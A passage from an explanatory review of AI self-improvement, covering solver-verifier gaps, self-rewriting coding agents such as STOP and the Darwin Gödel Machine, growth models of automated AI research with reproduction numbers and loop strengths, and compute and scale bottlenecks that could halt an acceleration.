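If the checker in the earlier example stayed equally good at telling right from wrong, accuracy would rise from 60 per cent to 82, 93 and then 98 per cent over three rounds. In practice the later rounds are harder, because the remaining mistakes are the ones the checker let through. On a question where the checker is more likely to accept the wrong answer than the right one, each round of selection makes the wrong answer more common.

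Song and colleagues found such a slowdown when they repeated the cycle with Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It closed at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, so the loop did not last longer in larger models.

The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right had fallen. The loop had made common correct answers more common and removed some rare ones that later rounds might have needed. Some of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models also came from learning the required answer format rather than mathematics.

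Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the idea into a growth equation. Let G be the part of the gap that the model can still close. Answering improves at the rate a·G and checking at the slower rate b·G, where a and b are constants. The gap therefore obeys

dG/dt = −(a − b)·G,

which means that it shrinks by the same percentage in every equal period. Adding up all the improvement in answering gives a total of

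G₀/(1 − b/a),

where G₀ is the gap at the start. This is the formula for the cascade of gains, with g = b/a, so the total is finite as long as checking improves more slowly than answering.

Sun and colleagues assume that b is smaller than a, and their experiments are consistent with this. They ran ten rounds of self-improvement on several small models and measured ability by how uncertain the models were about their answers. The results fitted an exponential curve approaching a limit well. For one model with a billion parameters, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per round, so each round closed a little over a fifth of the remaining gap to the limit. At that rate, the first round produces 24 per cent of the ten-round gain and the tenth less than 3 per cent. A version of the same model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning improved much more slowly, since it had a smaller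 gap to close.

Models can improve a lot before they reach the limit. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini went from 30 to 45 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 73 to 89 per cent on easier school problems. It was tested on the same questions used in its training, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

Both studies used small or older models, so they don't establish how large the gap is for today's best ones. They provide stronger evidence about the shape of the curve. A model that gets feedback only from itself improves by using the gap between how well it judges and how well it performs, and that gap shrinks unless its judgement improves as fast as its performance.

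### What an outside checker changes

An outside checker can add knowledge that the model lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a checker that uses its own, possibly mistaken, estimate of the truth and rejects generated data too far from it. They proved that with enough accepted data, retraining brings the model closer to that estimate. Without the checker, retraining changes the model only by random noise.

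A biased checker can limit a model's improvement or make the model worse. Suppose the truth is 100, the checker's best guess is 98, and each round moves the model halfway to that guess. A model that starts at 90 goes to 94, 96 and 97, improving every round, but it never gets past 98. A model that starts at 103 goes to 100.5, 99.25 and 98.6, so the first round brings it closer to the truth and every later round moves it further away.

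In one experiment, Yi and colleagues gave an image generator only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. A separate checker picked the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for retraining. After 40 rounds with a checker trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), while a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. The first generator had thus gained, through the checker, much of what the checker had learned from images the generator never saw. Quality plateaued early or even declined with weaker checkers, and it collapsed with no checker.

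Outside help also has to be better than what the model can already produce. Sun and colleagues added answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, to the training data of the two small models. On competition problems, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead, this raised scores by about 1 point for Phi-4-mini and 3 for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B beyond what self-improvement had achieved. On the school problems, self-improvement had already brought both models to within 3 points of DeepSeek-V3, and adding its answers made almost no difference to one model's score and slightly lowered the other's.

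Proof checkers and game rules are outside checkers that don't limit a model to near-human ability. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Its verdict doesn't depend on how good the model is, and it works just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved before. The rules of chess determine who has won even when both players are stronger than any human. Programs that learned by playing against themselves became better than any person at chess and Go.

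The limit then depends on whether the model can produce anything the checker should accept. A model that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts on average can learn from that proof, but if it never finds one, a perfect checker rejects every attempt and the model learns nothing. The loop therefore needs a supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. Self-play provides them automatically because the opponent improves at the same pace as the model.

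Newer systems try to do the same for reasoning. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes Absolute Zero, which creates its own reasoning tasks and checks them by running code, and R-Zero, which alternates between training a "Challenger" to set problems and a "Solver" to answer them. This removes one bottleneck if the new problems keep getting harder in useful ways.

Self-improvement has limits even with a perfect checker. A system learning a game can't improve beyond perfect play. A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving, and no comparable program can determine without an experiment whether a new idea in AI research will work. Selection can also make outputs less varied. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Ferbach and colleagues in which repeated selection for the highest reward leaves only the highest-scoring outputs.

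### Only proven improvements

Models can also rewrite their scaffolding, the software around them that lets them open files, run tests and try again. Scaffolding is ordinary code, so a model that is good at programming can edit it.

The ideal for such systems is the *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite will increase its expected success. If the assumptions behind the proofs are correct, no rewrite lowers its expected success.

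Requiring a proof for each change rules out harmful changes but does not guarantee fast progress. The machine may need longer and longer to find each proof, or the proven gains may keep getting smaller, so it could still converge or stall. It must also reject any good change it can't prove is good.

For today's AI systems, almost no change can be proved in advance to be an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent (a model plus its scaffolding). The effect of even this seemingly useful tool depends on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has a formal description of a large language model from which to prove what the effect will be. More generally, no procedure in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's formal framework can decide for every possible change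 whether it is an improvement. Practical systems therefore test changes instead of proving that they help.

### STOP

One of the first systems to rewrite its own code was STOP, the "Self-Taught Optimizer", which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a simple program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the best one. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve. STOP scores each new improver by the quality of the programs that improver produces, so the score directly measures its ability to improve other code.

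The same loop raised the average score over several rounds with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, but lowered it with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral models. However, the model itself never changed, and a few rounds on small programming tasks can't show where the scores would have ended up.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It begins with an agent that has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be picked next, but the system can pick any agent in the archive.

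Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements were practical, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts and choosing the best. Some useful changes came from agents that scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only the current best agent would have missed them.

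On the second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller, but it is more informative because a search that tries 80 agents on a small set of tasks will favour some that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

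Two control experiments help to explain the gains:

- In one, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never became better improvers. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off.
- In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. One bad change then made later improvements harder.

The full system beat both. The first control is the more relevant to self-improvement because it differs from the full system only in which agent does the editing. It plateaued early, which suggests that later agents in the full system were better at making improvements as well as at solving the benchmark tasks. A more direct test would give an early and a late agent the same code to improve and the same number of attempts, then compare the results.

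Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the gains were accelerating. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, averaging one new agent every four hours, and its computing costs were high.

The system also leaves much of the loop unchanged. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed, as is the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffolding can help a model use its abilities, but it can't give the model new knowledge except through its tools. Tests with other models show how much the two depend on each other:

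| Model | Original scaffolding | Evolved scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 with the newer Claude 3.7 did not improve the score with the original scaffolding, but raised it by 9.5 points with the evolved scaffolding. The evolved scaffolding raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by only 10 points. If scaffolding and models improve together, the combined gain may be larger than improving either alone would produce. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting a future system rewrite the code that trains its model, but did not try this because of the cost.

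### Improving the improver

Several successors address the problem that an agent that scores well may not produce descendants that do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how well each agent's whole line of descendants performs, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be a valuable parent. This is closer to measuring the ability to improve, although the descendants are still judged by their task scores.

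Other systems can edit more of the loop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, and it has improved performance in more than one field. This changes the step F itself, so only experiments can show whether the new procedures are better.

Better agents alone don't show that a system has become better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a system can keep producing agents with higher scores while using the same update strategy throughout. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang go further and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. The first control in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment is some evidence against this conclusion, at least for programming, but it comes from a research system tied to one kind of task. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang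 also find that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, some after only a few rounds of a model revising its own answers.

That system also depended on a human-built benchmark. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 successor, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents and keeps the standard fixed only for limited periods. This could keep the tests useful after the agents have mastered the original ones, but it also makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 60 per cent in one period may represent less ability than 50 per cent in the next. Researchers would have to test old and new agents against the same standard to find out whether such a loop is speeding up.

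## What decides whether AI-run AI research speeds up or slows down?

Researchers can rerun a coding agent's self-improvement with one part disabled and compare the scores, but nobody can do that with AI research as a whole. Economists instead start from a general model of how research produces ideas and work out what changes when AI does the research.

### The Jones model

The economist Jones (1995) proposed that model in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. By one measure A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because better methods cut the time needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text by that factor. The model is

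dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52 per cent, and with λ = 0.4 by 32 per cent.

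The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed staff raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples, so efficiency grows only as the square of time. In earlier growth models β was in effect zero, which implies that a country with more and more researchers should grow faster and faster. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this.

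With β above zero, efficiency can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if research labour also keeps growing. The gain from extra labour, λ times its growth rate, must cancel the loss from harder ideas, β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Dividing both sides of the Jones equation by A^(1−β) and adding up the changes over time shows that A^β is proportional to the running total of L^λ, once the starting level no longer matters. If labour grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative effort grows in proportion to labour, so doubling it multiplies A^β by 2^λ and A by 2^(λ/β). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also defines the returns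 as r if doubling the inputs multiplies the output by 2ʳ.

This makes r easier to estimate than λ or β, since it needs only two growth rates. If research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 15, r is 0.8.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, H. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, provided that the better methods make models cheaper to run as well as to train. Research labour is then L = H·A. A simulation by the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), likewise makes AI labour proportional to the level of software and holds computing power fixed. Putting H·A in place of L gives

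dA/dt = δ·H^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

This is the earlier power law, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently, when r > 1. Efficiency now appears twice on the right-hand side. Higher efficiency means more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but also harder remaining problems, which subtracts β.

The table compares two cases with β = 0.5, both starting with a doubling that takes one year.

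| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
| Time for ten doublings (1,000-fold) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (a million-fold) | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |

The second case stalls, but it has no ceiling, and efficiency eventually grows as the tenth power of time.

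Automation could also bring a long burst of progress even if r is 0.8. Suppose efficiency is doubling every year under human researchers, and AI then increases the supply of research labour 100-fold. With λ = 0.4, progress immediately becomes 100^0.4, or about 6.3, times as fast. The growth rate then falls as ideas get harder to find, but slowly, because it is proportional to A^(−0.1). It returns to its old level only after efficiency has risen 100-million-fold, which takes about 12 years. At the old pace, efficiency would have risen about 4,500-fold in that time. A physical limit might well end the burst sooner.

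### From efficiency back to research

The model so far assumes that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency provides 1 per cent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and follow the feedback around the loop in three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop strength is the product of three numbers:

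- the return to research, which is r in the Jones model;
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent;
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

Growth accelerates by itself if the loop strength, which is the product of the three numbers, is above 1. With r = 1.2, a response of 0.5 in the second step and a response of 1 in the third, the loop strength is only 0.6, so the loop stalls even though r is above 1. The scale used for capability doesn't affect the product. If a different scale doubled every percentage gain in capability, the third number would double and the second would halve.

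If all the elasticities stay constant, the growth exponent is

p = 1 + β × (loop strength − 1).

Two loops of the same strength can therefore accelerate at very different rates. At a strength of 1.2, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last if β is 0.5, but only about 1.4 per cent less if β is 0.1. An estimate of r or of loop strength shows whether growth will accelerate, but not how sharply.

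The second number is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from spending. A laboratory that spends its research budget efficiently would gain equally from another dollar spent on any input. If doubling every input also doubles research effort (constant returns), an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. For example, if running AI researchers takes 10 per cent of the budget, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort by 0.1 per cent. The second number is this share multiplied by the percentage increase in the number of AI researchers that would be worth as much as a 1 per cent gain in their capability.

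### Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient

Progress can slow down after full automation or accelerate before it, depending on the strength of the loop. By the spending argument, if we again assume that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency is worth 1 per cent more AI labour, the loop strength is r times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers.

If r is 0.8, the loop strength can't exceed 0.8, so the loop would stall even if AI's share of the research budget reached 100 per cent. If r is 2, growth accelerates once that share passes 50 per cent, with the rest going to people and experiments.

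Even a laboratory with no human researchers would have to pay to test ideas. If experiments took 40 per cent of its budget and AI researchers 60 per cent, and the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, r would have to exceed about 1.67 for growth to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the elasticities can change as the loop runs, so passing the threshold today doesn't guarantee that growth will keep accelerating.

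### Chips, data and revenue

The analysis so far has treated computing power as fixed, but AI can help design better chips, and a company with more capable AI can earn more and buy more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of such feedback loops. Some connect different fields of research, while others run through the economy, as higher output pays for more research.

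With several loops, one elasticity is no longer enough. The condition uses a table (in mathematics, a matrix) that shows how much a 1 per cent improvement in each quantity speeds up progress in every other. Take software and chips, with invented numbers:

| Increase in the speed of progress in | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.1% | 0.8% |

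The top row is the stalling case above, with p = 0.9. Better chips help because they raise H, whose exponent is λ = 0.4. Chip progress would also stall by itself, because its own elasticity is 0.8.

If software improves by 1 per cent and chips by 0.39 per cent, software progress speeds up by 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.39 = 1.056 per cent. Chip progress speeds up by 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.412 per cent. Each speed-up is about 1.056 times the improvement in that technology, and this common factor is the table's dominant eigenvalue. Because it is above 1, each speed rises by a larger percentage than the level, and growth accelerates. Two loops can therefore accelerate when they run together even if each would stall on its own.

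There is a quicker test for two quantities that each stall alone. Growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects, here 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, is larger than the product of the amounts by which each loop falls short of 1, here 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If software helped chip progress by only 0.02 per cent instead of 0.1, the first product would be 0.008, the eigenvalue would be about 0.95, and the pair would stall.

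Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of research automated in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. This suggests that quite weak links to other fields can matter a great deal. The six-year figure deserves less weight, because any fixed delay in the loop would prevent growth from becoming infinite. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

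Cunningham and colleagues add up three contributions when revenue pays for computing power and data:

- the software loop described above;
- a loop in which capability raises output, which pays for more training computing power and data, which raise capability again;
- a loop in which output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms.

If these contributed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate, though the software loop alone would stall. "Output" can mean national output or one company's revenue. A company can start to benefit long before AI visibly affects national output, since it only needs to earn enough to buy more chips.

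The second loop doesn't involve better algorithms, so in principle it could produce acceleration even if software research made no progress. Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly finds that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise economic growth by itself. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone. The loops through the wider economy are also slower than the software loop, and the eigenvalue condition doesn't show how long the acceleration would take to appear.

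### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev builds this delay into the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. As in the earlier cascade of gains, research is self-amplifying if a small extra gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle.

Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale, so that each step up the scale is an equal percentage cut in cost. The reproduction number is

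χ·a/σ.

Here a is the proportional boost that one more step of capability could give to research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. σ is the proportional loss of productivity per step because the remaining research is harder. Suppose a small step could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that boost reaches the next system. If research also becomes 1 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5 and the gain is amplified. If it becomes 2 per cent harder, the number is 0.75 and the gain fades.

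The threshold of 1 is closely related to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive. In the simple Jones model with AI labour, if capability is measured as the logarithm of A, the boost per step is λ and the loss is β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r.

The general speed of research doesn't appear in the formula. If a laboratory doubles its research pace by doubling its budget, it makes gains twice as fast, but its research also gets harder twice as fast, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification. A self-amplifying laboratory can also progress at an ordinary pace at first, when its reproduction number is only just above 1.

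### Delay and a finite frontier

Burtsev shows that a gain can't multiply faster than the development cycle allows. However much a laboratory spends on research, the growth rate of a small extra gain can't exceed

ln(reproduction number)/delay,

where the delay is the time between an improvement and its effect on later research. In other words, the gain can at most be multiplied by the reproduction number once per delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. If the delay falls to three months, the limit is about fivefold. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a six-month delay, the gain needs at least seven years to double, so anyone watching for an acceleration could miss its beginning.

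Self-amplification can also end by itself. In Burtsev's main scenarios, capability nears a frontier, which is the most that the current approach to AI can achieve. Research gets harder without limit as capability gets closer to it, so if the feedback stays finite, the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1. It may rise first, though, because Burtsev assumes that as AI becomes more capable, a larger fraction of its potential gains makes it through the development process.

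His scenarios differ only in the potential boost, a. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way there. The reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formulas.

| Potential boost, a | Highest reproduction number | Distance to the frontier covered when it falls below 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
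|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | never above 1 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | never above 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 30% | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 67% | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 87% | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a = 0.5, each cycle produces smaller gains than the last, but the feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With a = 3, amplification is weak and ends well before AGI, yet the later transition takes 12 years instead of 72. Feedback shortens the later transition much more than the earlier one because its effects accumulate.

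The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys from 2023 and 2025, and no data determine the boost or how quickly research gets harder. The positions of AGI and superintelligence are also assumptions. The scenarios do show that a temporary, barely visible period of amplification can have a large lasting effect. The frontier may not be final, since a new kind of AI model could move it outwards, immediately raise the reproduction number and start another burst.

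A shortage of hardware could delay these outcomes without changing the reproduction number. In one set of scenarios, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that supply grows by about a quarter each year. In the a = 3 scenario, hardware never causes a delay if the world has eight times the computing power AGI needs when the software is ready. If the world has twice what AGI needs, hardware starts to limit progress after AGI but before superintelligence. If it has three-quarters of what AGI needs, hardware delays AGI too.

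### Several laboratories together

Laboratories also learn from one another through published research, shared software, staff who change jobs and access to the same models. Burtsev puts these transfers in a table like the one for software and chips. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is on the diagonal, and the other entries measure how much a gain at one laboratory helps another.

If three identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gets 0.25 from each of the other two, a gain shared by all three reproduces at a rate of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. The group is therefore self-amplifying, even though gains at each laboratory would fade without the transfers.

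Burtsev compares three such networks. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. They reach AGI after 10.4 years and superintelligence 6.1 years later. In the second, laboratories below the threshold share a lot. They put in 20 per cent less effort, but reach AGI after 9.8 years and superintelligence only 2.8 years later. In the third, competing blocs put in 20 per cent more effort than the closed laboratories, but they share less than the open ones and their gains take a year to feed back. They reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, and superintelligence about 4.5 years later.

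These numbers are also illustrative, and the strong transfers in the open network are an assumption, but the threshold is calculated the same way for any numbers. A regulator who measured each laboratory's internal feedback and found every value below 1 could still miss that the industry as a whole was self-amplifying. An estimate of r from one company's records could miss this too if it left out what the company learns from its rivals.

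### Assumptions the models share

All these models reduce AI progress to one or a few numbers, such as efficiency and computing power. They also treat a gain in AI quality as equivalent to adding some number of researchers. That may work for writing code, where ten ordinary programmers can sometimes replace one excellent one, but it is less convincing when research needs an idea that none of the ten would have had.

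Most of these models also leave out delay. Burtsev's model is the exception, but its exact threshold for several laboratories comes from a version without delay.

Applying the models to the future also requires assuming that research by AI will face the same returns as research by people. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of effort so that they can use historical data to predict the effect of AI labour. Estimates from those data could be wrong in either direction. If thousands of copies of one model tend to try the same things, they will duplicate more work than people do, and the estimates of λ, and therefore of r, will be too high. If AI finds whole classes of improvement that people overlooked, the difficulty of finding new ideas will rise more slowly than before, and the estimate of r will be too low.

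## What could stop an acceleration after it has begun?

A loop that has begun to accelerate can slow down again, because the elasticities that drive it change as it runs. It may approach a finite frontier, as in Burtsev's scenarios, or hit a bottleneck, an input that research needs but better AI doesn't supply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list several possible bottlenecks: computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Each could put a ceiling on capability, turn the acceleration into a stall, or only delay it.

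### Thinking without experiments

Suppose every advance in AI takes one week of thinking and one experiment. Each month, a laboratory has enough researchers for 100 advances and enough computing power for 150 experiments. Unlimited AI researchers would raise its output only to 150 advances a month. Economists call such inputs perfect *complements*. If thinking could replace experiments entirely, the two would be perfect *substitutes*, and output would keep rising with the amount of thinking.

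Most pairs of inputs fall in between. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. In the standard formula, when both inputs start out equally important, unlimited amounts of one can multiply output by at most

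2^(σ/(1−σ)).

The limit is 2 when σ is 0.5 but 512 when σ is 0.9, so mild complements still allow a large increase. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. In its example, where σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

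This limits how fast progress can go, but not how far. Once research effort levels off, the laboratory behaves like one with a large, fixed staff. In the Jones model, its algorithms keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so the loop stalls.

### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the laboratories increased computing power per employee by a larger percentage than the relative price changed, computing power and staff are substitutes.

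The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. A loop with no new chips could then accelerate if r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

The second estimate counts experiments differently, because experiments may have to grow with the largest models to show what works at that scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided the computing power for research by the computing power for training. If both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Better algorithms don't raise that number either, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same factor. This measure gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. With σ at zero, the loop could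 accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, the ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. A ratio that was wrong but constant wouldn't affect the estimates. But if the ratio really changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, σ fell to 0.89, just on the complements side. (By the formula above, research effort could still grow more than 300-fold.)

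A randomised experiment could do better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. The differences in labour would have to be large. If labour and computing power are equally important, doubling labour alone raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small trial. With 100 times the labour, output would be about 2 times as high if σ is 0.5 and 30 times as high if σ is 2. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, researchers would also have to repeat the trial with models of different sizes.

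### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Laboratories can test some ideas in small experiments. If experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier training run gave reliable answers, laboratories could run 1,000 of them with the computing power of one full-size run. A fixed factor like this postpones the bottleneck but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, so that the number of useful experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers.

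Researchers disagree about whether small experiments are good enough. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Critics replied that researchers first found the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in training runs about ten million times smaller than the frontier runs of 2025. Both claims can be true, since researchers may find a promising idea in a small run but need a large one to confirm it.

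More thinking can also help a laboratory choose better experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI researcher that had to think more between experiments used its computing power 38 per cent more efficiently, although the margin of error includes zero gain.

### Algorithms that need scale

A laboratory that finds a better algorithm with small experiments may still need large training runs to benefit from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the period's main innovations, most of which produced less than a twofold gain. Together, the tested innovations produced a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying the separate results would predict. Adding published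 estimates for other innovations brought the total to about 76-fold.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the efficiency gain that the researchers could account for.

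The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. But if the pattern holds, software progress will slow when computing power stops growing, even if AI researchers keep finding better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training computing power, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further achieves nothing. With a fixed stock of chips, capability has a ceiling of T². Less extreme dependence on scale could cause a stall. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast with constant training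 computing power. That would halve r, turning an r of 1.6 into 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on a small scale, as some university groups already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

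### Buying more chips

More capable AI can also earn money to buy more chips. This would raise the ceiling in the extreme model, where ten times the computing power allows 100 times the capability, and could also prevent a stall. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's computing power grew at that rate and limited its research effort, an r of 0.8 would give a 2.6-fold efficiency gain every year, which is exponential growth without acceleration. For growth to accelerate, either revenue would have to keep raising the growth rate of the chip supply, or r would have to rise.

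Extra chips help less if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, because a laboratory that also enlarges its training runs needs larger experiments. Both money and local opposition constrain data-centre construction. Opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Growth spurts

AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. Suppose that training consists of two necessary processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. The computing power that each one needs is 1 divided by its efficiency, and the costs add up, so overall efficiency A satisfies

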